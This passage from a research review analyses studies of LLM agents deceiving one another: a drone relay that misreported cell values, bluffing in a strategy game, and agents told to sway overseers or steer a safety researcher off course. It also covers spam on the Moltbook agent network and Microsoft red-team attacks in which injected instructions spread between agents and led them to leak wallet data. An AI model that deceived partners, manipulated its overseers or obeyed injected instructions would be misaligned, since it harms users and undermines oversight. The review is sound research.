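One control shuffles the guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the round's sum but removes any consistent roles. Another shifts or rearranges the rounds to break the links between agents over time. With messages, an experimenter could shift A's posts by several rounds relative to B's actions. If A posts more warnings and B drives more slowly as their batteries run down, this slow trend will remain after the shift, so the experimenter can see how much of the link between A's posts and B's actions it explains.

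A further control replaces the language models with simple programs that cannot coordinate. Riedl's programs always guessed the middle of the remaining range. They received the same feedback as the models, so any structure in their behaviour had to come from the game.

Small samples also need a correction, because they make mutual information look larger than it is. For $r$ kinds of message, $c$ kinds of action and $N$ observations, the average excess when the two are unrelated is roughly

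$$\frac{(r-1)(c-1)}{2N\ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

With four kinds of message, four kinds of action and 20 rounds, the bias is about 0.3 bits, which could easily be mistaken for communication. With 200 rounds, it is about 0.03 bits. Riedl subtracted the typical value found in shuffled data and also used formulas that correct for the bias directly.

The choice of control can reverse the result. Riedl sorted the guesses into three ranges and tested for coordination between pairs of agents. After a simple correction for trends over time, Riedl found coordination in the groups with the plain and personality prompts, but not in the groups told to think about the other agents. With the simple programs as the baseline instead, only the groups told to think about the other agents showed coordination. Riedl considers the second test stricter and attributes the lack of detected coordination in those groups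 in the first test partly to sparse data. Two studies of messages that each reported a different one of these controls could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

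## Controlled experiments with language-model agents

Agents built on language models already share a language, so an experimenter can recognise a false statement from the first message without having to decipher an invented code.

An untrained receiver also has no reason to react to any symbol, so a sender has to establish a symbol's meaning before it can abuse it. A language model can act on a sentence straight away, and often does so without checking. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o four ambiguous or mistaken requests. The model queried all four when it answered the user directly, but none when it worked as part of a chain of agents. One user wanted to see the remains of the Colossus in Rhode Island, though the statue stood on the Greek island of Rhodes. The planning agent scheduled a museum visit to explore the statue's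 "mystery", and the booking agent confirmed the museum. The agents' narrow roles may partly explain this, since each agent's job was to produce a plan or a booking.

Most of these experiments also leave the models' weights unchanged, so a receiver can become sceptical only through what it reads during the run. It resembles the frozen teammates in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment, but unlike them it can remember an earlier lie if the conversation log is still in its context.

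### Vague impostors in Among Us

In the game Among Us, a few players are secretly impostors. They win by killing crewmates until the two sides are equal in number. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or by voting out every impostor. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 games of a text version with Llama 3.2, an open-weight model from 2024, playing every role. They ran 100 games in each of 11 configurations, with up to three impostors. When an agent reported a body or called a meeting, all surviving agents spoke in three rounds and then voted. The prompt gave each agent its role and objectives but no instruction to lie.

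Google's Gemini then classified the deceptive messages. It labelled 91.2% as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language, such as a player saying they were somewhere near the storage room but didn't really see anything. Only 2.2% were outright falsehoods, and 0.7% concealed a relevant fact. Gemini could not classify the rest. None of these types predicted who won, but falsehoods were so rare that the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect from them.

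About 98% of all messages were directives, such as a suggestion to check the electrical room next, which are neither true nor false. Only 1.7% of the impostors' messages stated a fact, compared with 0.5% of the crewmates'. The agents made too few factual claims to lie often, so infrequent lying does not show that they preferred ambiguity to lying. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages open falsehood but not vagueness, which is plausible, but they did not compare models with and without such training.

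A bigger problem with the equivocation figure is that the label does not separate misleading vagueness from ignorance. Equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who had no killings to hide, and a crewmate who has seen nothing will speak vaguely too. Gemini agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 messages. That agreement is weak evidence that the labels are accurate, because a coder who answered "equivocation" every time would match about 91% of Gemini's labels.

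Games with more ejections also contained more equivocation (a correlation of 0.57), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. However, a vote follows three rounds of talk, so games with many ejections tend to contain more messages of every kind. The share of messages that contained equivocation would be a better test.

Crews won more often if they managed to eject players, but the number and length of discussions made little difference. Impostors still won most games, and an impostor doesn't need to lie convincingly if the crew can't organise a vote.

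### A relay that swapped the values

Huang and colleagues tested a sender with more to gain from a specific falsehood. Two drones explore a grid whose cells are worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. In each round, a coordinator picks several target cells and sends them, with their true values, to one drone, the relay. The relay passes this information to its partner, which has no other source. The partner chooses a cell first, and the relay chooses from those left. The prompt told both drones to maximise the team's score first and their own score second.

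Over eight runs of four rounds, the relay reported 72 of 128 values falsely, or 56%. It misreported in every run, with rates from 37.5% to 75%. The most common changes were small ones, a 2 reported as a 1 or a 1 reported as a 2. One run went as follows:

| Round | True values of the four cells | Reported values | Partner got | Relay got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0, −1 | 1 | 2 |
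| 2 | 1, −1, 0, 2 | 2, −1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | −1, 0, 2, 1 | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 0, −1 | 2, −1, 0, −1 | 1 | 2 |

In each round, the relay made the second-best cell look like the best. The partner took it, and the relay kept the best cell for itself. In the last round, the relay even described the best cell as a hazard.

All eight errors are in the eight cells worth 1 or 2, and all are in the same direction. Careless copying would not produce this pattern. Eight errors placed at random among the 16 cells would land on exactly those cells about once in 12,870 runs. Huang and colleagues picked this run as an illustration, so the pattern may be less clear in the others.

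The lies did not lower the team's score in this run. With honest reports, the partner would have taken the 2 each time and the relay the 1. The team would still have scored 12, but the partner would have scored 8 of those points instead of 4. The relay's lies therefore satisfied both of its instructions, in the order given. They also don't count as manipulation, at least by comparison with a closed channel. A partner that picked one of the four cells blindly would average half a point per round, or 2 points in all, which is half of what the partner scored with the lying relay.

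The experiment had no control condition in which the relay had nothing to gain, so it can't show how much of the misreporting came from the relay's personal goal. The partner also had no way to check the reported values. If it had learned each cell's true value after visiting it, and remembered it, it would have had good reason to distrust the relay by the second round.

False statements also spread between agents that are not competing. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, one agent summarised a technical report on a product, a second turned the summary into an advertisement, and a third polished it. The judge, GPT-5, found 61 distortions across the runs: 32 omissions, 24 exaggerations, three misrepresentations and two fabrications. In one case, the first agent noted in its summary that a phone's digital zoom could reduce clarity, but the second advertised the zoom as free of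 any loss in quality. That fits the definition of a lie, since the second agent had the correct information. The third agent repeated the claim but had not seen the summary, so its version was an honest error. Neither agent gained anything from misleading the other.

### Announced attacks that did not happen

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studied statements about the future. Twenty GPT-5-mini agents, each linked to about five neighbours, managed industry and armies for up to 40 turns. An agent could attack one neighbour per turn, and if its army was larger, it took some of the neighbour's industry. Polluting industry and armies used up a shared biosphere, and if it ran out, everyone lost.

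The word "gaslighting" in the paper's subtitle refers to the researchers telling the agents that green industry could regenerate the biosphere, which was false in the simulation. The agents deceived each other through their declarations. Before each turn, an agent could announce which neighbour it would attack next, or that it would attack nobody. The researchers compared about 18,700 of these declarations with what the agents then did. They called it a bluff if an agent announced an attack and made none, a diversion if it attacked a different agent from the one it had named, and a backstab if it promised peace and attacked.

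| | Lying not mentioned | Lying permitted |
|---|---|---|
| All false declarations | 44% | 65% |
| Diversions | 17% | 34% |
| Bluffs and backstabs | 27% | 31% |

Permission to lie raised the total by 21 points, 17 of them from diversions. Backstabs made up between about 0.4% and 2% of declarations in all conditions.

The 44% may include honest changes of plan as well as lies. Agents declared their plans one turn ahead, and by the time they acted, their neighbours had armed, fought or disappeared. An agent that sincerely planned to attack a weak neighbour, but held back because the neighbour had built up its army, would count as a bluffer. Identifying a lie would require knowing what the agent planned when it made the declaration. The increase when agents were told they could lie is better evidence, because plans presumably changed for such reasons in both conditions. However, telling an agent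 that it may lie also suggests that it should.

Backstabs were rare as a share of all declarations, and Bhandary and colleagues wonder whether the agents avoided open betrayal because they feared retaliation. But only a promise of peace can end in a backstab, so the share of those promises that agents broke may be much higher. If one declaration in ten promised peace, a backstab rate of 2% would mean that agents broke one promise in five.

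The declarations still contained information about the agents' plans. Without permission to lie, 56% came true, and with it, 35% did. An agent with five neighbours has six options each turn, including not attacking, so a declaration unrelated to its plans would come true about 17% of the time if all options were equally likely.

When the channel was opened, the share of games that ended in the collapse of the biosphere fell from 40% to 7%, although attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per game. The messages to neighbours may not have caused these changes. Each agent also saw its own previous declaration, and writing down a plan and rereading it may have helped it to think ahead. Scrambling the neighbours' declarations, as in the tests for text messages, would separate the two effects.

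### What reputation changed

In some games, Bhandary and colleagues showed each agent a summary of how truthful its neighbours had been so far. The overall rate of false declarations barely changed, although game theory gives a reason to expect more honesty when a liar stands to lose its neighbours' trust. Backstabs were already rare and became rarer.

The games nevertheless went better:

| | Biosphere left at the end | Agents surviving |
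|---|---|---|
| No permission to lie, no reputation | 40% | 26% |
| Permission only | 46% | 40% |
| Reputation only | 54% | 32% |
| Both | 61% | 47% |

One explanation is that agents discounted declarations from unreliable neighbours, which would help them even if nobody became more honest. The researchers didn't measure this. Losing trust may also have hurt the liars very little, because an agent that wins by force does not depend much on being believed. In the condition for honesty, that would mean $h$, the value of trust in later rounds, was small.

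Surprisingly, permission to lie also raised survival by about 15 points, both with and without reputation, even though more declarations were false and attacks increased. The experiment does not explain this result.

Agents that were told how much of the biosphere was left bluffed more and used fewer diversions, but the share of false declarations stayed between 65% and 70%. When the biosphere started out large, agents that could see its level preserved 57% of it, compared with 73% for agents that could not. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that the agents became less cautious once they knew the biosphere was safe. According to the paper's abstract, this information reduced depletion, but the detailed results do not support that claim. Each condition had only five runs.

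Reputation can also fail because liars influence the scores. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an internal platform where agents rated one another and a false claim about one agent spread widely despite the ratings.

### Agents told to influence a peer

In the experiments so far, the agents had goals that deception could serve, but nobody told them to deceive. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) explicitly told agents to deceive, to measure what current models can do when they try. They tested models from several developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20.

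In one experiment, two assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. The first assistant scored 1 for the slot its user preferred, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a bad one or no meeting. In the baseline, the researchers told it to negotiate fairly. In the other conditions, they told it to get its user's preferred slot by persuasion, deception or coercion (threatening bad consequences). Each pair of models negotiated 100 times per condition.

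| Instruction | Got preferred slot | No deal | Highest average score these figures allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

The instruction to deceive raised the first assistant's average score by 0.28 or 0.29, depending on whether the analysis excluded runs where the assistant did not follow the prompt. The instruction raised the score in 15 of 18 model pairs and lowered it in none. In the baseline, where the assistant negotiated honestly, it got its preferred slot only 2.7% of the time.

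The last column shows why persuasion hardly changed the average. Persuasion won the preferred slot far more often than the baseline did, but it also left a third of the pairs without a meeting, usually when the persuader turned down a compromise from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The coercion runs had a limit of eight turns instead of twelve, so their share of failed negotiations is probably too high.

The second experiment reproduced a setting in which two AI researchers work in parallel on the safety problem of how to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. They shared a forum, a leaderboard and files. One of them had a hidden instruction to draw the other towards an unproductive line of research using only persuasion. This raised by 21.4 percentage points the share of runs in which the other researcher substantially changed direction. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, the increase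 was more than 62 points. The effect was clear in 12 of 23 pairs.

GPT-4.1-mini read the second researcher's session and the forum to judge how far that researcher had shifted. The result depends on that judgement and on the threshold between a small shift and a real change. The persuader also does not need to say anything false. It can mislead a colleague about its motives using only arguments it could defend, and a listener that checks facts would find nothing wrong with them.

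In three further experiments, an agent sought approval from an overseer agent. Prompting the agent to influence the overseer raised approval rates, and prompting it to deceive raised them most. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of influence. Baseline runs ended with the overseer's first decision, but an agent with an influence prompt could continue after a rejection, which gave the overseer more chances to approve regardless of what the agent wrote.

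All of these numbers come from agents following an instruction. They show what could happen if somebody deployed an agent with such a prompt, but not how often an ordinary assistant would start to deceive. Smith and colleagues also did not control for whether the models recognised they were being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or worse because nothing real is at stake.

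### Agents that buy from other agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, covers a whole purchase. Agents acting for consumers search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, optionally negotiate, and pay. The researchers used synthetic consumers and businesses to measure how much the two sides gain and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias. They concluded that both the agents and the rules of the market need more work.

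Such a simulation can test for manipulation in the strict sense because it records what each purchase was worth to the consumer and can be compared with a market without agents. A buying agent may be misled by an exaggerated claim and still leave its user better off than a plain list of prices would have.

A test that only counts how often a buying agent falls for a false claim would not measure whether the user lost anything as a result, or the damage to honest businesses that lost the sale.

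### Spontaneous, permitted and instructed deception

Deception is spontaneous if it arises from an agent's goals and situation, without any mention of lying in the prompt. It is permitted if the prompt allows it and instructed if the prompt demands it. The experiments differ in this respect, and in what they count:

| Experiment | What the prompt contained | What the researchers counted | Result |
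|---|---|---|---|
| Among Us | A role that has to stay hidden | Falsehoods, as a share of deceptive messages | 2.2% |
| Drone relay | A team goal and a personal goal | Wrong values, as a share of reported values | 56% |
| Attack declarations | No mention of lying | Declarations that did not match the next action | 44% |
| Attack declarations | Permission to lie | Declarations that did not match the next action | 65% |
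| Scheduling | An instruction to deceive | Change in the deceiver's score, from 0 to 1 | +0.28 |

Averaging these results would be meaningless because they measure different things. The first percentage is a share of deceptive messages, and the second is a share of all reported values. If an agent sends 100 messages, of which 20 are misleading and five of those are false, its rate of falsehood is 5% of all messages or 25% of misleading ones. The scheduling result measures how well deception worked, not how often it occurred.

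The two games also offer different opportunities for deception. The relay could gain from a lie in every round, and its partner had no way to detect it. An impostor in Among Us faces witnesses, and may survive a meeting by saying nothing of interest. The gap between 2% and 56% therefore mostly reflects differences between the games.

The word "spontaneous" needs some caution, because neither experiment shows a model acting on a motive of its own. In Among Us, the rules make concealment part of the impostor's job, so a model that hides its role is arguably just following them. The relay's instruction to maximise its own score points less directly to deception, but the researchers still wrote it.

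Comparisons within one experiment are much more useful than single rates. Bhandary and colleagues kept the game, the model and the counting rule the same and changed only whether agents had permission to deceive, so the rise from 44% to 65% suggests that permission increased deception. *Evolving Deception* found the same pattern in bidding agents, which deceived by default and deceived more with permission.

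Prompts control deception only loosely. Smith and colleagues, in their experiments with overseers, told some agents to persuade but forbade them to make anything up. Those agents made false claims in 57% of conversations, compared with 3.5% in the baseline. Pushing agents strongly towards a goal was enough to make them state falsehoods that the same prompt prohibited. Sorting agents by prompt into honest persuaders and instructed deceivers would therefore place many false statements in the honest group.

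It can also be hard to tell whether an agent knew that a claim was false. Smith and colleagues told agents to deceive, then asked them whether they had written anything they believed to be untrue. Among the agents that had made false claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 admitted it 18% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 100%. A study that counted only admitted lies would therefore make the most candid model appear to lie the most. Records of what an agent had read are a safer basis for judging whether it knew a claim was false.

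A fair comparison would use one game and one model, with agents randomly assigned to prompts that forbid lying, don't mention it, permit it or require it. Researchers would count false statements the same way under every prompt, and separately record whether the receiver believed them and what it lost.

### Whether weak models explain the rare lies

Lies were rare in Among Us and did not help, while deception worked very well in the scheduling experiment. One obvious explanation is that Llama 3.2 is far less capable than the models Smith and colleagues used, and a good alibi requires the impostor to remember where it was, where the others think it was, and what it has already told them.

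Milkowski and Weninger cite earlier work on Among Us in which models trained to reason were often good at deceiving and worse at detecting deception. Huang and colleagues asked pairs of agents running on GPT-4o-mini to pass a secret number through a monitor that blocked anything numerical, without agreeing on a code beforehand. The agents failed in all ten runs because their hints were either plain enough for the monitor to block or too obscure for the other agent to use. In a warehouse task with a penalty for standing idle, the same model kept to its assigned job in all ten runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash abandoned its job in nine out of ten to earn more points. More capable models may thus be both better at covert communication and quicker to abandon their assigned roles when they gain by it, although the secret-number experiment tested only one model.

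But unlike the impostors, the scheduling agents were instructed to deceive. They also faced a single partner with limited means of checking what they said, while the impostors faced a group that could compare accounts. Either difference could produce a large gap even if both games used the same model.

General ability doesn't predict influence well. In the research experiment, GPT-5.4 had little or no measurable effect on its colleague, while Grok 4.1 Fast, a lighter model, had a large effect on at least two of three targets. Some models also score low because they refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined in 95% of conversations when Smith and colleagues told it to coerce an overseer, so its low score there is little evidence of how skilled it is.

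A weak listener can also hide a speaker's skill. All the crewmates in Among Us also ran on Llama 3.2, and if they vote more or less at random, a good alibi will work no better than a bad one. To separate the effects of speaker and listener skill, researchers would have to pair strong and weak speakers with strong and weak listeners in the same game. The scheduling experiment, which mixed models, suggests that the listener matters a great deal. Persuasion lowered the persuader's score in five of the six pairs where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the listener, and raised it in seven of the 12 pairs with the other two listeners.

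## Spam, empty talk and false claims on live agent networks

On a live network, an agent may hear from thousands of senders, and nobody assigns their roles or records what they knew. The agent has to choose what to read as well as what to believe, which makes spam a much bigger problem than in a two-player game.

### What spam costs a reader

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and its operator pays for every token (a word or part of a word) it reads. An agent usually passes its recent history through the model again at each step, so the operator may pay for the same useless message several times. Irrelevant text can also make the model's answers worse, as it did for the smaller model in one of Zhang and Emu's tests.

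Suppose an agent checks a message board every 30 minutes and reads at most the 200 newest messages. Two useful messages arrive each minute. Each message is 22 tokens long, the median length that Shekkizhar and Earle found in *Interaction Theater* (2026) for comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The other figures are assumptions, including a price of $2 per million tokens read. A steady spammer adds eight messages a minute, while a burst adds 5,000 in the minute before the agent's visit:

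| | Messages since last visit | Messages read | Useful messages read | Cost of visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spam | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0.26 cents |
| Steady spam | 300 | 200 | 40 | 0.88 cents |
| Burst | 5,060 | 200 | almost none | 0.88 cents |

Steady spam costs this agent about 30 cents a day. Missing a third of the useful messages could easily cost it more, especially if one of them was a warning. If 10,000 agents read the same board, the spam costs them about $3,000 a day in total. The spammer spends about $2.50 to write it at $10 per million tokens, or less if a script repeats a fixed text.

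A fee for posting would shift some of this cost to the sender. At one cent per message, the steady spammer would pay $115 a day, while an agent that posts five messages a day would pay five cents. A scam that earns $200 a day would still be profitable, and if an attacker posted from stolen accounts, the owners of those accounts would pay the fees. None of the live studies below tested a fee.

Repetition also makes a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a seller is dishonest, and an accusation is three times as likely if the seller is dishonest as if the seller is honest. Three independent accusations raise the probability to 75%. If the second and third accusers copied the first, the correct figure is 25%, and further copies should not change it. An agent that counts accusations without checking where they came from will be far too confident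 that the seller is dishonest.

### A forum that agents visit on a timer

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and resembles Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and forums for different topics. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps a language model working in the background on a user's computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), these agents download a checklist from Moltbook at regular intervals and follow it, which may involve commenting or posting. On 5 February, Moltbook shortened the interval from about four hours to 30 minutes.

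An agent may therefore comment because its timer went off, even if it has nothing to add. In its report on a security study of Moltbook, the technology news site The Decoder attributes the high comment counts to agents that kept rereading posts and commenting on them again. In Shekkizhar and Earle's data, one agent commented 1,002 times on a single post.

### Whether comments respond to posts

Shekkizhar and Earle combined three public collections of Moltbook data, with about 800,000 posts and 3.5 million comments from the first three weeks. To test whether a comment was about the post above it, they removed common words such as "the" from both texts, then divided the number of words the texts shared by the number of different words in the two combined. This ratio is the Jaccard similarity, $J$. If a post contains "roadmap", "constraint", "plan" and "mood", and a comment contains "constraint",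 "plan" and "budget", they share two of five different words, so $J$ is 0.4.

Some words turn up under almost any post on a forum for AI agents, so the researchers subtracted the comment's average similarity to ten random posts:

$$\text{specificity} = J(c, p) - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=1}^{10} J(c, p_r)$$

Here $c$ is the comment, $p$ is the post it appears under and $p_r$ is a random post. The random posts serve a similar purpose to the mismatched messages in a scrambling test. In a sample of about 50,000 pairs, 65% of comments had no vocabulary that linked them to the post they appeared under.

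A comment can discuss a post in different words, so Shekkizhar and Earle also compared the texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Of the comments that shared no words with their post, 29% were noticeably related to it in meaning. Word overlap alone therefore overstates how many comments are generic, though most of these comments were generic by both measures.

A language model classed 28% of 2,000 comments as spam, 22% as off-topic and 13% as substantive. The sample was built from fixed numbers of comments with high, zero and negative specificity, so the 28% is not a direct estimate of the platform's spam rate. Reweighting the groups to match the 65% figure gives a rate of roughly 23% to 29%, if the high-specificity comments are typical of the remaining 35%. The labels are also uncertain, because a second model assigned the same category in only two thirds of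 the cases it checked.

Comments added fewer new words as a thread went on. On average, 32% of the words in the fifteenth comment were new to the thread, compared with 10% in the thirtieth. Some of this decline would occur in any discussion, because people also reuse common words. The study had no human threads for comparison.

Other studies also found little conversation. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) describes early activity as a mix of posts that many agents reacted to separately and posts that got little response. Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days and found that 60% received no comments. For posts that did, the median time to the first comment was 55 seconds. In 91% of threads with comments, the post's author never commented.

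An agent that writes an empty comment may still act on an instruction in the post. For Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, security researchers placed posts on Moltbook that led agents to contact a harmless web address. More than 1,000 distinct endpoints in over 70 countries did so in less than a week. This is better evidence of positive listening than any overlap of words, because the researchers introduced the message and recorded the resulting action.

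### What "one post in five" counts

The security company 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, used a language model to classify 228,684 Moltbook posts from 28 January to 13 February. It labelled 18.28% as harmful:

| Label | Share of posts | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.70% | Insults, harassment and hate speech |
| Manipulative | 12.88% | Pressure, such as flattery, appeals to fear and demands for obedience |
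| Malicious | 1.48% | Scams, theft of passwords or keys, and harmful commands |
| Harmful, type not assigned | 0.22% | |

Most of the flagged posts were labelled "manipulative", which is the least reliable label. When people checked about 400 posts, they disagreed with the model most often about this label, and 10a Labs warns that it may be too broad. The label describes a style of writing, so a post that has it may not be manipulative in the sense of leaving a reader worse off than if there were no channel. The evidence for the malicious posts is stronger because a security specialist reviewed them for signs of a technical threat, but 10a Labs did not measure whether any of them harmed a reader.

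Zerhoudi and colleagues used similar labels but a different classifier, on a later and larger set of posts and comments. They labelled 27.6% of them toxic, manipulative or malicious. Their malicious share was 7.2%, almost five times 10a Labs' figure. The classifiers may not explain the whole gap, because the two studies covered different material. Neither total is a reliable rate for agent networks in general.

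Neither total is a spam rate. 10a Labs had no label for spam, so it could count a pointless but friendly post as benign. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 63% of all posts were in one general forum and that 64% of the posts there were automated commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens, so these commands made up about 40% of all posts. Moltbook marked only 10% of posts as spam, so it must have missed at least three quarters of the commands.

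The figure of 5,000 posts a minute comes from a single burst on 31 January, when one account posted 4,999 near-identical messages in one minute. Over the whole period, the dataset averages about nine posts a minute. 10a Labs links this burst and a second campaign to two accounts that probably had the same human operator. The two scripted campaigns produced 7,179 posts. If the classifier labelled all of them harmful, they account for about a sixth of the harmful posts, and excluding them lowers the harmful share from 18.3% to 15.6%.

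Some of the spam contained false claims. One comment in Shekkizhar and Earle's sample offered to reveal a secret to the first 100 followers of an account called ClaudeOpenBot and warned that only 92 places remained. As with the hotel agent's claim that one room remained, an outsider cannot tell from the post whether this was a lie or an unsupported claim.

### How much people wrote or directed

No one can draw conclusions about agents from these posts without knowing whether agents wrote them. A Moltbook post could come from an agent following its checklist, an agent whose owner told it what to write, a simple script, or a person. Even an agent that posts unprompted follows files in which its owner described its personality and interests.

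Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate these cases by timing. An agent on a timer should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person's prompts should make the intervals irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts by their average, and classified the account as autonomous if the result was below 0.5 and human-influenced if it was above 1. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% were autonomous by this test, 55% human-influenced, and the rest unclear. Another 46,094 accounts, or 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify.

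The labels are open to doubt because an agent's timing can be irregular without human influence. If an agent posts ten times at four-hour intervals and then 50 times at 30-minute intervals because Moltbook has changed the timer, it scores about 1.2, and Li's test would call it human-influenced although nobody intervened. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 busiest persistent accounts acted at irregular intervals, but their typical gaps were under four minutes. One acted almost 59,000 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. No person types that fast, so irregular timing can also come from a script that works in bursts.

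Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which every agent needed new login details. In the first six hours after the restart, 88% of active accounts had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall, which Li attributes to people reconnecting their agents by hand. But Li attributes the high share of autonomous accounts over the first few days to agents on timers resuming before people did. These explanations conflict, and Li had no accounts whose real operators were known.

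Li's test is more useful for assessing the posts that made Moltbook famous. Li traced six themes, including claims of consciousness and a religion about crustaceans, to their first appearance. None began with an account that the test classed as autonomous, and four showed signs of human involvement. Little evidence supported headlines that treated these posts as spontaneous AI behaviour.

Nobody knows how many people were behind the accounts. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, the security company Wiz found that about 1.5 million agent accounts belonged to only 17,000 people. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 linked accounts on the social network X, nearly all with exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But one person can open many X accounts, so this does not rule out bot farms. Of the linked accounts, 71% had a default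 picture and no description. The two counts also cover different groups, since most registered agents never posted.

Wiz could also access the keys that proved agents' identities, which an outsider could have used to post as any of those agents. Better protection for keys would prevent this impersonation, but it would not show whether a person or a model wrote a post, or whether one person controlled a hundred accounts.

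These doubts about authorship matter less for anyone reading the posts than for research on agents. As 10a Labs points out, a scam is dangerous whether a person or an agent wrote it. The Moltbook figures can therefore describe what an agent was likely to encounter there, but not how often agents choose to deceive. The controlled experiments are better evidence on that question because researchers know the sender's instructions.

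### What happened when Moltbook changed its rules

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instructions to date six rule changes, then compared activity before and after. They conclude that hard limits work and that gentle advice does not. Their data support this less clearly than they suggest, because several things usually changed at once:

| Change | Before | After | What else happened |
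|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on new accounts, 8 February | 32.9 actions on an account's first day | 4.0 | Comments fell sharply across the platform |
| Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the general forum, 14 February | 24,055 cryptocurrency posts a day there | 4,167 | Other posts there also fell |
| Puzzle before posting, 25 February | 8.3% of posts marked as spam | 15.6% | Moltbook relaxed its rules on following other agents |
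| New checklist, about 1 March | 33,868 posts a day | 17,616 | Many instructions changed together |

The number of cryptocurrency posts in the forum fell by 83% after the ban on them, but the ban probably didn't cause most of that drop. Cryptocurrency's share of posts there only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%, which means that all other posts also fell by about 79%.

The limits on new accounts allowed three posts and 20 comments in the first 24 hours. After the limits took effect, new accounts were far less active on their first day, but their average number of posts fell only from 3.8 to 3.6. That average is still above the three-post limit, so either some accounts got around it or the researchers counted the first day differently.

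An earlier limit on Moltbook shows that a rule in an instruction file depends on each sender to follow it, whereas a server can reject extra messages. From 31 January, Moltbook's instructions allowed 100 comments a day, with 20 seconds between them. Li found that four accounts wrote about 118,000 comments on 5 February alone, and that when they targeted the same post, two of them often commented within seconds of each other. The four accounts produced 32% of the comments in Li's first sample. Their share then dropped to 0.5%, which Li associates with action by the platform, although the accounts' operator may have stopped for other reasons.

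The puzzle required a little computation for each post instead of a fee. It may stop a simple script, but language models solve such puzzles easily. The share of posts marked as spam nearly doubled after the puzzle was introduced. This does not prove that readers saw more spam, because the share waiting for verification also rose, from 29% to 67%, and under the new rule a post was not public until it passed. The number of verified posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, while total posts rose by 160%. The comparison is also unclear because posts already had a verification status before 25 February, and 10a Labs dates a first test for posting to early February.

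The new checklist included an instruction not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. This is the most plausible success of the four, because the instruction addressed a known cause of empty posts. However, the data covered only four days after the researchers' cut-off date, and no similar group of agents kept the old checklist.

*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) counted 202,213 posts by 3,479 authors between 19 April and 3 May. The busiest tenth of authors wrote 78% of them. One account averaged a post every 3.4 minutes for 15 days. Limiting how often each account can post could remove much of this volume, if operators could not easily move to new accounts.

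### Messages that spread through Microsoft's network

Microsoft Research tested attacks on an internal network of more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on several OpenAI models and had weeks of conversation history. They could post in a forum, send direct messages, trade, and rate one another. The researchers started the attacks themselves, so they knew where each message came from, which nobody could establish on Moltbook.

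In the first attack, one agent received a message disguised as a game, with instructions to disclose private information about its owner's wallet and pass the instructions on. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed private data. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes. It used over 100 model calls, which the agents' owners would have had to pay for.

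The loop ended only when the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take. By then, every agent had disclosed data, and the limits could also have stopped the agents from doing useful work. The network also required 30 minutes between forum posts, but this did not prevent a chain of direct messages. Microsoft Research proposes limiting how many times a message can pass from agent to agent and holding back suspicious messages, but did not test either measure.

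The false accusation against one agent spread in the forum instead. The attacker persuaded a trusted agent to make the accusation and prompted a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Other agents invented supporting details, such as a claim that the accused agent had been looking for access permissions. An agent that called the thread a witch hunt got more downvotes than upvotes.

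Those comments contained no independent evidence for the accusation. A record of each claim's origin, or provenance, would have let readers discount the copies. It would have helped less with invented details, because an agent that makes something up is a new source. Readers would also need to know what that agent had observed.

In another test, the attacker used three accounts with official-sounding names to ask agents about a fictitious audit. Each account named the other two as colleagues who could confirm the story. Many agents complied, and one disclosed details of its private conversations after all three accounts contacted it within eight seconds. Checking a claim with several senders is normally sensible, but it fails when one attacker controls most of them, as does Sun and colleagues' voting defence.

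Some agents refused because agreement among accounts did not prove authority. Microsoft Research proposes making fake accounts harder to create and checking whether sources are independent. Requiring a verified owner for each account would help against fake accounts, but two owners can still work together.

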